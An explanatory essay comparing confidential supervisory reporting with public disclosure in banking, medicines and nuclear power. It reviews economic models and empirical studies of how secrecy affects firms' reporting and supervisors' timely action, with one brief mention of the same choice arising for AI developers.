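# Confidential reporting to supervisors and public disclosure: which leads to timely action on emerging risks

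## How confidential supervision and public disclosure work

Confidential supervision and public disclosure are two ways of dealing with risks that a firm can see and outsiders cannot. Under confidential supervision, a firm must reveal its risks to an official body, which keeps the information secret. Under public disclosure, the firm or its supervisor must publish the information. Many regimes mix the two, keeping information confidential at first, or in part, and publishing it after a set time or once a problem passes a set threshold. Banking is the usual example of confidential supervision, while medicine monitoring leans towards disclosure and nuclear power has some of each. Legislators now face the same choice over AI developers.

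The easiest way to compare the regimes is to follow one warning through each and ask who notices the problem, who has a right to hear about it, who else can find out, and who can force a change.

### Banks

Four US agencies examine banks and credit unions. The one that matters most here is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks; the others are the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve and the National Credit Union Administration. Together they oversee more than 8,500 institutions and give each one a confidential grade, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The grade, CAMELS, takes its name from capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It determines how closely examiners watch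 a bank, what business the bank may enter and how much capital it must hold, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026). At first, supervisors did not show the ratings even to the bank's own managers, a detail that the banking lawyer Tahyar (2018) recalls in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*

Suppose an examiner notices that a bank has funded long-term loans with deposits that customers could withdraw overnight. The examiner can record a supervisory finding, a weakness that the bank must correct. US agencies call this a "matter requiring attention". Under the OCC's examiner manual, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), each finding covers a single concern and sets out its cause, its likely consequences, the expected remedy and the managers' commitment to a deadline. Examiners send the finding in writing to the board and senior management,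 and must check that the remedy works before closing it.

A joint OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 narrowed what examiners may cite, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Unless the bank has broken a banking law, examiners may cite a practice only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and either has already done material financial harm or can reasonably be expected to harm the bank or threaten the deposit insurance fund. Harms that are possible but not reasonably foreseeable do not count. An examiner with a vaguer concern can send managers a "supervisory observation", but the OCC does not allow examiners to require a response or track whether one comes. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe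 or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The foreseeability threshold matters for emerging risks because early evidence is often too thin to meet it.

If the bank does not correct the weakness, the agency can escalate. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The OCC starts with informal action, typically a memorandum of understanding, which is a written agreement with the bank that is neither legally binding nor public. The next step is a formal enforcement order, which is legally binding. A federal court can enforce a cease-and-desist order, and the OCC has grounds to put a bank into receivership if it wilfully violates one. The OCC aims to present a proposed action within 180 days of the start of the examination that prompted it. It can skip steps, and according to the manual, gradual escalation may not suit a bank close to failure.

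The public normally learns of the examiner's concern only when the agency publishes an order, and the OCC can delay or withhold publication in exceptional circumstances. Until then, with narrow exceptions, the bank may not reveal a non-public action or a draft order. Outsiders can still see many of the bank's figures, but almost none of the examiner's judgement of them. Banks file public quarterly financial statements, listed banks must also comply with securities law, and the Federal Reserve has published stress-test results for the largest banks since 2009.

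### The legal basis of bank examination secrecy

Congress never required bank supervision to be secret. In *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline*, Mathewson (1986) traced the policy to regulators and found that Congress knew of it and accepted it. One of the few early statutes on the subject, Section 28(a) of the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, let the Comptroller publish a national bank's examination report if the bank had not made the recommended corrections within 120 days. The Comptroller could therefore use the threat of publication to press a bank to comply. In 1939 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could share examination reports on Bank of America with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that the Commission could not make them public.

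The Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which gives the public access to federal records on request, exempted material "contained in or related to" bank examination reports. Agencies may withhold such records but are not required to. According to Tahyar, the banking regulators wrote the exemption's wording and then used it to extend secrecy well beyond the traditional examination.

A separate criminal statute forbids examiners to reveal what they find, but no federal statute expressly forbids anyone else to do so. For bankers, the agencies have relied on a regulation from the late 1960s that makes examination reports the regulator's property. Under this theory, a banker who passes one on may be violating the general law against stealing government property. Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* finds that theory less credible than the other grounds.

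Agencies have begun to relax this confidentiality. The OCC (2026) proposed in August to delete the reference to criminal penalties from its rules and to let banks share examination material, under safeguards, with affiliates, contractors, merger partners and a few others. It would also release records at least 25 years old on request unless it had good cause to refuse. The FDIC has proposed similar changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. Neither proposal would give depositors access to current examination findings.

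### Medicines

Once a medicine is on sale, a patient or doctor is often the first to notice a problem, and can report it to the manufacturer or directly to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the manufacturer to tell the FDA within 15 calendar days about any event that is both serious (such as a death, a hospital stay, a lasting disability or a birth defect) and unexpected, meaning not listed on the drug's current label. The manufacturer reports other events in batches, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly.

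This threshold is far lower than the one for banks. The company must report the event whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, and the report does not count as an admission. But when an event arises in a study that the company runs after approval, the 15-day duty applies only if the company, which has the most to lose, judges that the drug may reasonably have been the cause.

Much of what reaches the agency becomes public. The FDA has been handling about six million reports a year on all its products. It used to publish them quarterly and now publishes them in real time through a new database. The drug reports moved there on 11 March 2026, according to FDA's *Archived Quarterly Reports*. The agency withholds the names of patients, doctors and hospitals. The previous database also left out the narrative of each case, which readers could get only through a freedom-of-information request,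 as Kaylor noted in *FDA begins publishing daily adverse drug reports for drugs biologics*. Without the narrative, readers can't easily tell a drug's effect from the illness it was treating. The reports are also often incomplete or duplicated.

Someone therefore has to look for safety signals, which are patterns suggesting that a product may cause a harm not yet established. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified* describes a 2007 law under which the agency must screen its reports every two weeks and post a list of possible signals every quarter. Listing a drug means only that the agency is looking into it. The agency keeps each list current until it has either acted on every signal or decided that it need not act, so the public record shows inaction as well as action.

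The 2007 law also let the FDA order changes to a drug's label, which it previously had to negotiate. The agency can also withdraw a drug's approval, including when the company fails to report. Doctors can act before the FDA does by prescribing something else. A bank's depositors could similarly move their money elsewhere, and the fear that they would is the main reason for keeping them uninformed.

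### Nuclear plants

A single nuclear plant can be subject to three regimes at once. In the United States, the operator's staff or government inspectors stationed at the site usually find a fault. Long-standing rules require the operator to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to shut down, within one to eight hours, depending on how serious the event is. The Commission publishes most of these notices, along with inspection reports and colour-coded assessments of each plant, but withholds details that would help an attacker.

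The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced engineers to review each plant. Their evaluations go to the utility's executives, not the public. The Institute has no legal power to compel anything. Its influence comes from chief executives who dislike ranking below their peers, and from insurers who take its evaluations into account. The World Association of Nuclear Operators runs similar reviews internationally.

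The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a state's declarations with what they find. The agency publishes a summary of its conclusions but keeps most of the detail confidential. Its board can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot itself force a government to comply.

### Reasons for and against secrecy

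Bank regulators have feared runs for more than a century. In a case Mathewson retells from a 1908 banking journal, a newspaper falsely reported that an employee of a New York bank had fled with its money and that accountants were working through the night to find out how much. Depositors ran on the bank, though the employee was on sick leave and the supposed accountants were workmen repairing the fixtures. True information can also cause runs. In the early 1930s the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender to struggling banks, published the names of its borrowers. Runs frequently followed, and other banks that needed help became reluctant to ask for it.

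That reluctance leads to the argument from candour, which is that a bank expecting publication may tell its examiner less, and the examiner may soften the criticism. In a 1955 court case the Treasury argued that disclosure would make managers slow to supply information, and the OCC makes much the same case today. George (2020), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City and a former examiner, added in *Confidentially Speaking* that publicity might also expose customers' data, commercial secrets and weaknesses in critical systems.

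Some of these reasons for confidentiality apply more widely than others. The argument about runs is strong where knowledge of a weakness makes the weakness worse, as with a bank whose depositors are nervous. By contrast, publishing a report of liver damage does not make a drug more toxic, although it may frighten some patients off a treatment they need. The security argument applies wherever an attacker could use the information. The argument from candour could apply in any industry, but it rests on a prediction about how firms behave, which evidence can test.

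One argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot hold a supervisor accountable if they cannot tell whether it is doing its job. The OCC now concedes that its rules put too much weight on confidentiality. Brookings adds that customers keep dealing with banks whose abusive practices examiners have already recorded, and that well-run banks cannot show investors their good marks. Secrecy can also delay action directly. Congress gave regulators cease-and-desist powers in 1966, but regulators used them sparingly because a public order might set off the run they wanted to prevent. Mathewson called this the essential paradox of confidential supervision.

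Bad news does not always cause panic. George recalls that in the late 1980s Citi was the first bank to set aside a large sum against its Latin American loans. Many expected this to alarm investors, but it reassured them. The published stress tests of 2009 also helped to calm the public. George would consider publishing material findings where financial stability is not at risk, and sees the most benefit at the largest banks, whose investors pay attention.

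### The four dates

Whether a regime works is partly a question of timing. Timely action means a step that reduces the risk, taken after the warning and before the main harm. To judge it in any particular case one needs four dates:

- **Detection:** when someone first had evidence that a competent colleague would have treated as a warning.
- **Notice:** when the supervisor received that evidence.
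- **Action:** when the firm, the supervisor or anyone else first did something that lowered the risk.
- **Public knowledge:** when outsiders could have learned of the problem.

Action is timely if it comes before the main harm, and the gaps between dates help to show where delays occurred. A long gap between detection and notice suggests that the firm was slow to report or that the rules did not require it to. Sometimes an insider, meaning an employee or contractor, ends this delay by reporting what the organisation has not disclosed. A long gap between notice and action suggests a delay at the supervisor, which may reflect slow investigation, weak powers or forbearance, a supervisor's choice not to act on a known problem.

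A regulator can meet its deadline and still act too late. If an OCC examination begins on 1 March and the agency proposes an order on 28 August, it has met its 180-day target, but the order is too late if the bank failed in July. A letter asking for a plan counts as action only if it reduces the risk.

Establishing the dates takes some care. Investigators usually reconstruct detection afterwards, when they already know which of many memos mattered, so the warning looks clearer than it was. Harm from a drug builds up patient by patient, so an action can come too late for some patients and in time for others. Public knowledge of a bank's problems may itself cause a run, so early publication alone is not a success.

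### The selection problem

A bigger difficulty is that the successes of confidential supervision stay hidden. The record stays confidential when a bank fixes a problem an examiner raised, but if the bank collapses, legislators hold hearings and an inspector general publishes the correspondence. Anyone who studies only the published cases will therefore see mostly warnings that failed.

A list of scandals can show how confidential supervision fails and where delays arise, but not how often it fails or that disclosure would have done better. Suppose examiners in one country record 1,000 serious weaknesses and banks correct 990 of them in time, while examiners in another record 20 and banks correct 10. Each country has ten failures, ten inquiries and a similar set of damning reports, although the first system worked 99% of the time and the second 50%. Outsiders can't tell the two systems apart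 from the reports because they don't know how many warnings there were.

Supervisors cannot settle the question by vouching for successes that the public cannot see. George, who joined the Kansas City Fed in 1982, could not recall one failed bank that had been "well capitalized, well managed, and well supervised". That may well be right, but much of the evidence on whether a bank was well supervised is confidential, and people may infer poor supervision from the failure itself. The evidence on public regimes is also biased, because false alarms are visible but the problems that firms fixed or concealed to avoid publication are not.

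Better evidence must include cases that ended without public attention. Researchers can compare similar firms before and after a change in what the law makes public, or use a supervisor's complete records, including findings it closed without incident. The OCC's proposed release of 25-year-old files would help with the second approach, but only slowly. It will come too late for some periods. Brookings reports that officials destroyed some old examination records so that scholars could not obtain them.

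## What theory predicts about secrecy and action

For action on a risk to be timely, someone who knows about the problem has to report it, and whoever receives the report has to act before the harm occurs. The chance of timely action is therefore the chance of a report times the chance that the recipient then acts in time. Most models of secrecy and disclosure concern one of these two steps.

In a hypothetical example, firms under confidential supervision report 90% of their serious problems and the supervisor acts in time on 30% of those reports, so 27% of problems receive timely action (0.9 × 0.3). Under public disclosure, firms report only 50% of their problems, but investors, customers and a supervisor embarrassed by the publicity act in time on 60% of those reports, so 30% of problems receive timely action (0.5 × 0.6). Secrecy therefore produces almost twice as many reports but slightly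 less timely action. If the confidential supervisor acted in time on 40% of reports instead, secrecy would lead to timely action on 36% of problems, more than the 30% under disclosure. The argument that secrecy encourages candour concerns only the share of problems reported, so it can be correct without establishing which system produces more timely action.

### Whether firms report bad news

The standard model of candour comes from the economist Edward Prescott, whose *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) argues that publishing what supervisors learn makes it harder for them to learn it. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) gives the reasoning without the mathematics. An examiner cannot see everything in a bank and depends partly on what the bank hands over. A bank that reveals bad news already faces demands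 for changes from the supervisor. If the supervisor also publishes the news, the bank faces the market's reaction as well. A healthy bank has little to fear from that, but a weak one may keep quiet. The supervisor then loses information from the banks it most needs to hear from, or spends more to get it.

The same model explains why banks are not allowed to publish their own grades. CAMELS grades run from 1, the best, to 5. If banks could reveal them, those with a 1 would do so at once, to avoid looking average. Investors would then assume that any silent bank had a 2 or worse, so banks with a 2 would have a reason to reveal theirs. This would continue down the scale until only the weakest banks stayed silent, and investors could infer their grades from their silence. Allowing banks to disclose their grades would therefore have much the same effect as forcing them to.

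Prescott's conclusion depends on how heavily the supervisor can punish a lie and how much benefit publication brings. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings*, the economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt argue that banks have reasons to mislead a supervisor even in private, so Prescott's model already needs penalties. The model also leaves out any benefit from market discipline, the pressure that investors put on a risky bank by charging it more or refusing to fund it. If that benefit is real, they argue, the answer is to raise the penalties and publish. This seems right for facts that an examiner can check later, such as those in a loan file, but less convincing for a manager's private doubts, since nobody can prove that the manager had them.

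Publication can also reduce what supervisors learn from share prices. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, studied the tests in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe recession. Traders who research banks at their own expense have less to gain once official results are out. If they stop, share prices reflect less information about banks and become less useful to supervisors who watch them for warnings.

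Goldstein and Sapra found three other drawbacks. Managers facing a published test may choose investments that pay off quickly over ones worth more in the long run. Depositors may overreact to published news because each has to guess what the others will do. Banks may also lose the ability to insure one another, as Goldstein and Yaron Leitner showed in a separate model. For example, say a bank needs assets of at least 100 to avoid a run, and one of two banks has 110 while the other has 90. If nobody knows which is which, both will agree to pool their risks, and both survive with 100. Once a supervisor publishes the figures, the stronger bank has no reason to agree. If there is also a third bank with 70, the average drops to 90 and pooling cannot save all three, so the supervisor does best to identify the third bank without revealing which of the other two is stronger.

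In that model, secrecy is better when banks are healthy on average, and partial disclosure is better when they are not. The finance scholar Chaigneau gives similar advice in Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*. This advice suits a supervisor who wants to stop a panic. But it favors secrecy in good times, when a warning about an emerging risk is most useful because there is still room to act on it.

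Goldstein and Sapra nevertheless favour publishing stress test results, because they believe this makes the financial system as a whole more stable. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests*, they would publish each bank's exposures in detail but keep the Federal Reserve's models secret, so that banks could not use them to prepare for the test. They give little weight to commercial secrecy, because the business a bank loses when its secrets leak goes to a competitor, so the loss to society may be small. Prescott and Slivinski also accept publishing stress tests, since a test meant to reassure investors cannot do so in secret, but they object to publishing routine examinations.

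### Whether supervisors act

Even a fully informed supervisor may delay acting. Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor offered one explanation in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993). In their model, a supervisor monitors a bank's risks and later decides whether to close it. Closing the bank suggests that the supervisor monitored it badly, so a supervisor who cares about looking competent lets weak banks stay open longer than is best for the public. Banks that expect this leniency take more risk from the start. In the model Repullo presents in *Regulation, Supervision, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2025), banks take less risk under a tougher supervisor.

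The delay need not be selfish. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, assume a supervisor who wants only what is best for society. Depositors cannot judge banks for themselves and rely on the supervisor to keep bad ones out. When the supervisor closes a bank, depositors learn that a bad one got through, and they may flee other banks that the same supervisor approved, even banks with no connection to the first. Where quiet forbearance would prevent this, the supervisor leaves the bad bank open if

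L − pR < W − r.

L is what the bad bank's assets would sell for today, and pR is what they would yield on average if the bank stayed open, so the left side is the immediate gain from closing it. On the right, W is the value of keeping the other banks in business, and r is what depositors could earn elsewhere.

Whether the law should permit such secrecy depends on the supervisor's reputation. If the reputation is very strong, depositors don't withdraw their money after a closure, so the supervisor closes bad banks promptly and secrecy makes no difference. If it is middling, secrecy prevents runs on banks that society would rather keep open. If it is weak, people will deposit only if they know that bad banks will close, and the law should force the supervisor to publish. Publication removes the motive for delay because once depositors know about the bad bank, the supervisor's reputation has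 already suffered and waiting only adds to the losses.

Morrison and White cite Britain's experience in the financial crisis. Northern Rock suffered a run after the Bank of England announced emergency support in 2007, whereas HBOS and RBS later received secret loans and suffered no such run. This contrast fits the model but doesn't establish it, because it involves only three banks, which were rescued at different stages of the crisis.

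A supervisor may also delay action simply because closing banks in a crisis does so much damage. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015) models a regulator who cannot commit in advance to being strict. Publication would probably do less to reduce this kind of delay, because the regulator is not hiding anything.

Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that examiners often put off downgrading a bank for several quarters or longer, even when its condition is clearly poor, for fear of being wrong. Publication could shorten or lengthen this delay. Outsiders could challenge an examiner who waited, but a mistaken downgrade would be more embarrassing in public than in private, which gives examiners a reason to wait for more evidence.

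### When candour has to be bought

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) shows how honest reporting can come at the expense of action, though the opening example treats the two as separate. In this model, a bank knows whether it is weak, and the supervisor's own analysis detects a weak bank with probability m. Weak banks ought to raise more capital, which is expensive. The worst penalty for lying is having to raise that capital after all, so a weak bank that claims to be strong avoids raising it with probability 1 − m. To make honesty worthwhile, the supervisor must let weak banks that admit their weakness avoid raising capital at least as often. If the supervisor's analysis catches 80% of lies, it must exempt at least 20% of the weak banks that tell the truth.

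With secrecy, then, every weak bank reports and the supervisor acts on a share m of them. With publication, no weak bank confesses. The supervisor investigates every bank, and whenever it learns nothing it requires more capital as a precaution. All the weak banks end up with enough capital, even though none of them reported a problem, and some strong banks hold capital that they do not need. Publication is the better policy when

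(1 − m)[(1 − q)G − K] > (1 − q)c,

where q is the chance that a bank is strong, G the gain from making a weak bank behave prudently, K the extra cost of the precautionary capital and c the cost of an investigation. The left side shrinks as m grows. Berlin therefore predicts that disclosure is more likely to be the better choice when the supervisor's own model is inaccurate, which is likely with a new kind of risk. But the result relies on a supervisor with the power to impose precautions without proof. Without that power, a supervisor that learned nothing would do nothing.

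Berlin's result also depends on limits to punishment. If supervisors could impose very large penalties for lying, they could easily obtain honest reports, and secrecy would always be better. Mehran and Spatt instead want higher penalties to make publication safe. They disagree with Berlin because they expect outsiders to use the information well, whereas depositors in Berlin's model cannot investigate a bank. Berlin's model also assumes that investors can see when a supervisor makes a bank raise capital. If they could not, secrecy would always be better, as it is for Prescott.

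### Who watches the supervisor

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways a legislature can check whether an agency is doing its job. With "police patrols", legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups the means to spot the agency's failures and complain, for instance through access to records, hearings and the courts. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms. Patrols waste time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong and miss problems outside the sample, while the people who raise an alarm do much of the work of finding the problem.

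Confidential supervision keeps most outsiders from seeing the evidence they would need to raise concerns, so oversight falls to regular reviews by inspectors general and legislative committees. Outsiders can help only if somebody understands the evidence and has a reason to speak up. A technical risk that poses a small threat to everyone may go unnoticed even if the documents are public.

It also matters which information outsiders get, because they can correct an examiner's mistake only if they have the underlying figures. In an earlier post, *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Mehran and Spatt argued that outsiders might have raised the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, if they had known more about its investments and uninsured deposits. In their later post, they concede that publishing the examiners' assessments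 probably would not have helped, because the assessments were inadequate.

Publication can discipline a supervisor even when investors learn nothing new about the banks. Goldstein and Sapra suggest that the 2009 US stress tests succeeded largely because the Federal Reserve had to announce beforehand the standard for passing and the consequences of failing. In a footnote, Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge that publicity may force supervisors to act early. They add that a supervisor who must publish may be tempted to distort the results, and suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails.

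### Private persuasion and the threat of publicity

Some theories combine secrecy and publicity in sequence. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence. The theory predicts that most cases will end in persuasion, because the firm can see what comes next. This depends on the firm believing that the regulator will escalate. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is to shut the firm down will rarely dare to use it. Publicity can be one of these steps, since it usually hurts more than a private letter and less than losing a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators who bargain in private grow too close to firms. Their remedy was to give public-interest groups access to the regulator's information,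 a seat at the negotiations and the right to sue.

In principle, US bank supervisors can escalate from confidential findings to public orders. But a bank that knows its supervisor fears a run can ignore the threat of disclosure. A fixed deadline for publication could solve this problem by removing the supervisor's discretion. The 1933 law on unpublished examination reports had a 120-day deadline, but it let the Comptroller choose not to publish.

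Return to the invented numbers and suppose that the law requires publication 90 days after a firm reports a problem.

| Regime (all numbers invented) | Chance of a report | Chance of timely action on a report | Overall chance of timely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Immediate publication | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Publication after 90 days, with a deadline that everyone believes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
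| Publication after 90 days, with a deadline that often slips | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

A credible deadline raises the chance of action because the firm and the supervisor both want a remedy in place by day 90. It lowers the chance of a report, but by less than immediate publication does, because a firm that works quickly can announce the problem and the solution together. The deadline works better than permanent secrecy whenever action rises by a larger factor than reporting falls. Here action doubles, so the chance of a report could fall to 0.45 before secrecy became the better choice. A deadline that often slips is the worst option, because firms still fear exposure but neither they nor the supervisor hurry to act.

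The deadline should also be longer than a repair takes but shorter than the time until harm. A 90-day deadline does little if the harm would come on day 60. If a bank's losses exceed its capital, repair may be impossible within 90 days, so its managers have almost as much reason to hide the losses as under immediate publication. Deadlines should work best when someone other than the firm holds the evidence, as when outside researchers find software flaws, because the firm cannot then prevent the report.

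### Predictions and open questions

Each model implies something that researchers could look for.

| Model | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Prescott | When publication begins, weak banks tell examiners less and supervisors spend more on examinations. Strong banks change little. |
| Goldstein and Sapra | Once official results are public, traders research banks less and managers favour quick returns. |
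| Boot and Thakor | Supervisors are slow to close banks that they monitored themselves. A newly appointed supervisor acts sooner. |
| Morrison and White | After a closure, depositors leave unconnected banks with the same supervisor. Supervisors are gentler with large, old banks than with young or foreign ones. |
| Berlin | Under secrecy, supervisors go easy on some banks that admit to weakness, and do so more often where their own analysis is poor. |
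| McCubbins and Schwartz | Outsiders catch more of an agency's failures when they can see its records. |
| Ayres and Braithwaite | Firms correct more private findings after seeing a regulator escalate against someone else. With a publication deadline, many corrections come shortly before it. |

Both models predict delay, so late action alone would not show which is right. Boot and Thakor's supervisor delays even when insurance covers every deposit and no run is possible, while Morrison and White's delays only to protect other banks. Delay at a small, fully insured bank whose closure would alarm nobody would therefore support Boot and Thakor's model. The reason for delay matters because publication is a remedy when supervisors are protecting themselves but may do harm when their fear of contagion is justified.

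Theory cannot establish how large any of these effects are. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, found little economic theory about supervision as distinct from the rules that supervisors enforce. Most of it concerns banks, where news of a problem can make the problem worse, so the models are less useful for drugs or reactors.

Theory also cannot show which reports would disappear, although Prescott's model suggests that they would be the most serious. Suppose that ten of every hundred problems are grave, and that public disclosure leads firms to withhold all ten. Under the invented numbers, disclosure would still bring timely action on 30 problems, compared with 27 under secrecy. But none of the 30 would be grave, while a confidential supervisor that treated all problems alike would act in time on two or three of the grave ones.

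## Studies of bank supervision before and after publication

The models do not establish how much risk confidential supervision removes by itself, or how much changes when supervisors have to publish. Both are hard to measure because supervisors spend most of their time on the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison might suggest that close supervision makes banks riskier even if it reduces risk. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which some banks received more supervision or publicity for reasons unrelated to their financial condition.

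### Banks that get extra attention

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that a mid-sized bank gets more supervisory attention in a Federal Reserve district of small banks than in a district of large ones, because managers in each district concentrate on their own biggest banks. The twelve districts still have the borders that officials drew under a 1913 law, although the banking business has shifted a great deal since. In December 2014 the largest banking group in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion.

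Examiners' time records for 2006 to 2014 confirmed this. Banks ranked roughly fifth or higher in their district received more than twice the hours predicted by their size, complexity, performance and confidential ratings. For each quarter from 1991 to 2014, the researchers then matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, which gave them 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks.

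The top-ranked banks had about 25% fewer non-performing loans (those on which borrowers are well behind), but this result was only weakly significant. Their return on assets varied 60% as much as that of the matched banks. They were about as profitable and grew no more slowly, and their advantage was greatest in downturns. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20% increase in examiner hours is associated with a 9–10% fall in earnings volatility. That fall moves a bank as far from default as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

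Failures were too rare in this sample to study directly. The study also excludes the very largest banks, because no bank of similar size ranks low in another district. Some unmeasured advantage of being a big bank in a small district could explain part of the result, although the result held under several changes to the matching. The data on hours also do not show how examiners used their time. Most of their findings would have been confidential, but throughout these years a bank that ignored them risked a public enforcement order, so the study measures confidential supervision backed by a threat of publicity.

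### A district that lost its supervisors

Evidence from the early 1980s, before US agencies had to publish their orders, does not have that problem. It concerns savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. The supervisors who visited thrifts worked for twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks. In September 1983 the bank for the ninth district, which stretched from Mississippi to New Mexico, moved from Little Rock to Dallas with a few months' notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 thrifts.

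Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. They compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with federally chartered thrifts elsewhere, which followed the same rules but kept their supervisors. Before the move, risky property lending had followed parallel trends in the two groups. Afterwards, its share of assets rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more at the ninth-district thrifts than at the others, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The ninth-district thrifts also grew 15–21% faster. The average thrift's regulatory capital was then only about 3.5% of its assets, so even modest losses on the extra loans could have made many of the district's thrifts insolvent.

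Falling oil prices seem unlikely to explain the increase in risk, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the results. Similar commercial banks in the ninth district, which had different supervisors, showed no such increase. The build-up of risk also stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent about 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive inspections.

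The unsupervised thrifts' reported capital ratios rose slightly compared with those of other thrifts, because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets. Publishing the headline ratios would have made these thrifts look safer to a casual reader as they became riskier, so disclosure of a firm's own figures is of limited use when nobody checks them.

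Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurer $5.4 billion. They inferred these numbers from the relation between risky assets and failure in other districts, so they are less certain than the results on lending. The lack of supervisors also delayed closures. Thrifts that failed in the ninth district were about three times as likely as other failed thrifts to have had less than the required capital a year earlier.

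The experiment is strong evidence that confidential supervision can restrain risk. But it compares supervision with almost no supervision, so it cannot show whether publishing the findings would have restrained the thrifts more.

*Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides from Columbia SIPA, summarises newer research that also suggests supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail and that their ratings add information not found in public data. Earlier intervention lowers the cost of failures to the deposit insurer, but it also tightens credit. If supervisors usually detect problems in time, the most important delays in banking are more likely to arise between detecting a problem and acting on it.

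### Two examiners, one bank

How quickly supervisors act also depends on which agency they work for. State and federal agencies take turns examining state-chartered banks in the United States, every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare the CAMELS ratings the two gave the same bank. The law sets the schedule, so whether a bank is in trouble doesn't affect which agency examines it.

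The sample covered 1996 to 2010 and was limited to banks with assets below $10 billion and a grade of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told American Banker that the results also held when weaker banks were included. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse loans under federal examiners, which suggests that strict examiners make banks admit losses sooner.

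The comparison is within each bank, so differences between banks cannot explain the gap. But the comparison does not show which examiner was right, because a strict grade can be too strict. Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. This suggests that the leniency was harmful, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of grades because states differ in many other ways.

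Both examiners graded the same banks under the same rules and with the same degree of secrecy, so secrecy alone did not produce the leniency. It did prevent outsiders such as depositors from seeing that a bank's grade depended partly on which examiner's turn it was.

### The 1989 publication law

Until 1989, US supervisors did not have to publish their formal enforcement orders. The FDIC proposed publishing them in 1985, the year after the costly failure of Continental Illinois. Banks warned of runs, only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the proposal, and it stalled. In August 1989, in response to the thrift crisis, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which required the agencies to publish every final order. Examination reports and CAMELS ratings stayed secret.

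To study the effect, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, had to find unpublished orders. Their freedom-of-information requests failed, so they used the termination notices that agencies had to publish when they lifted an old order after August 1989. Each notice named the bank and gave the date of the original order. They combined these notices with the later public orders to assemble a sample of 1,105 commercial banks that received a severe order between 1985 and 1997. They matched these with 920 banks that received no severe order but were of similar size and in the same counties.

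They then estimated the rate at which banks received a first order, using a model of the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + dD).

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate, each x is a feature of the bank, such as its capital ratio or the quality of its loans, and D is 0 before the law and 1 after it. The estimate of d was 1.61. Since e^1.61 is about 5, after the law a bank with the same features received an order at about five times the earlier rate.

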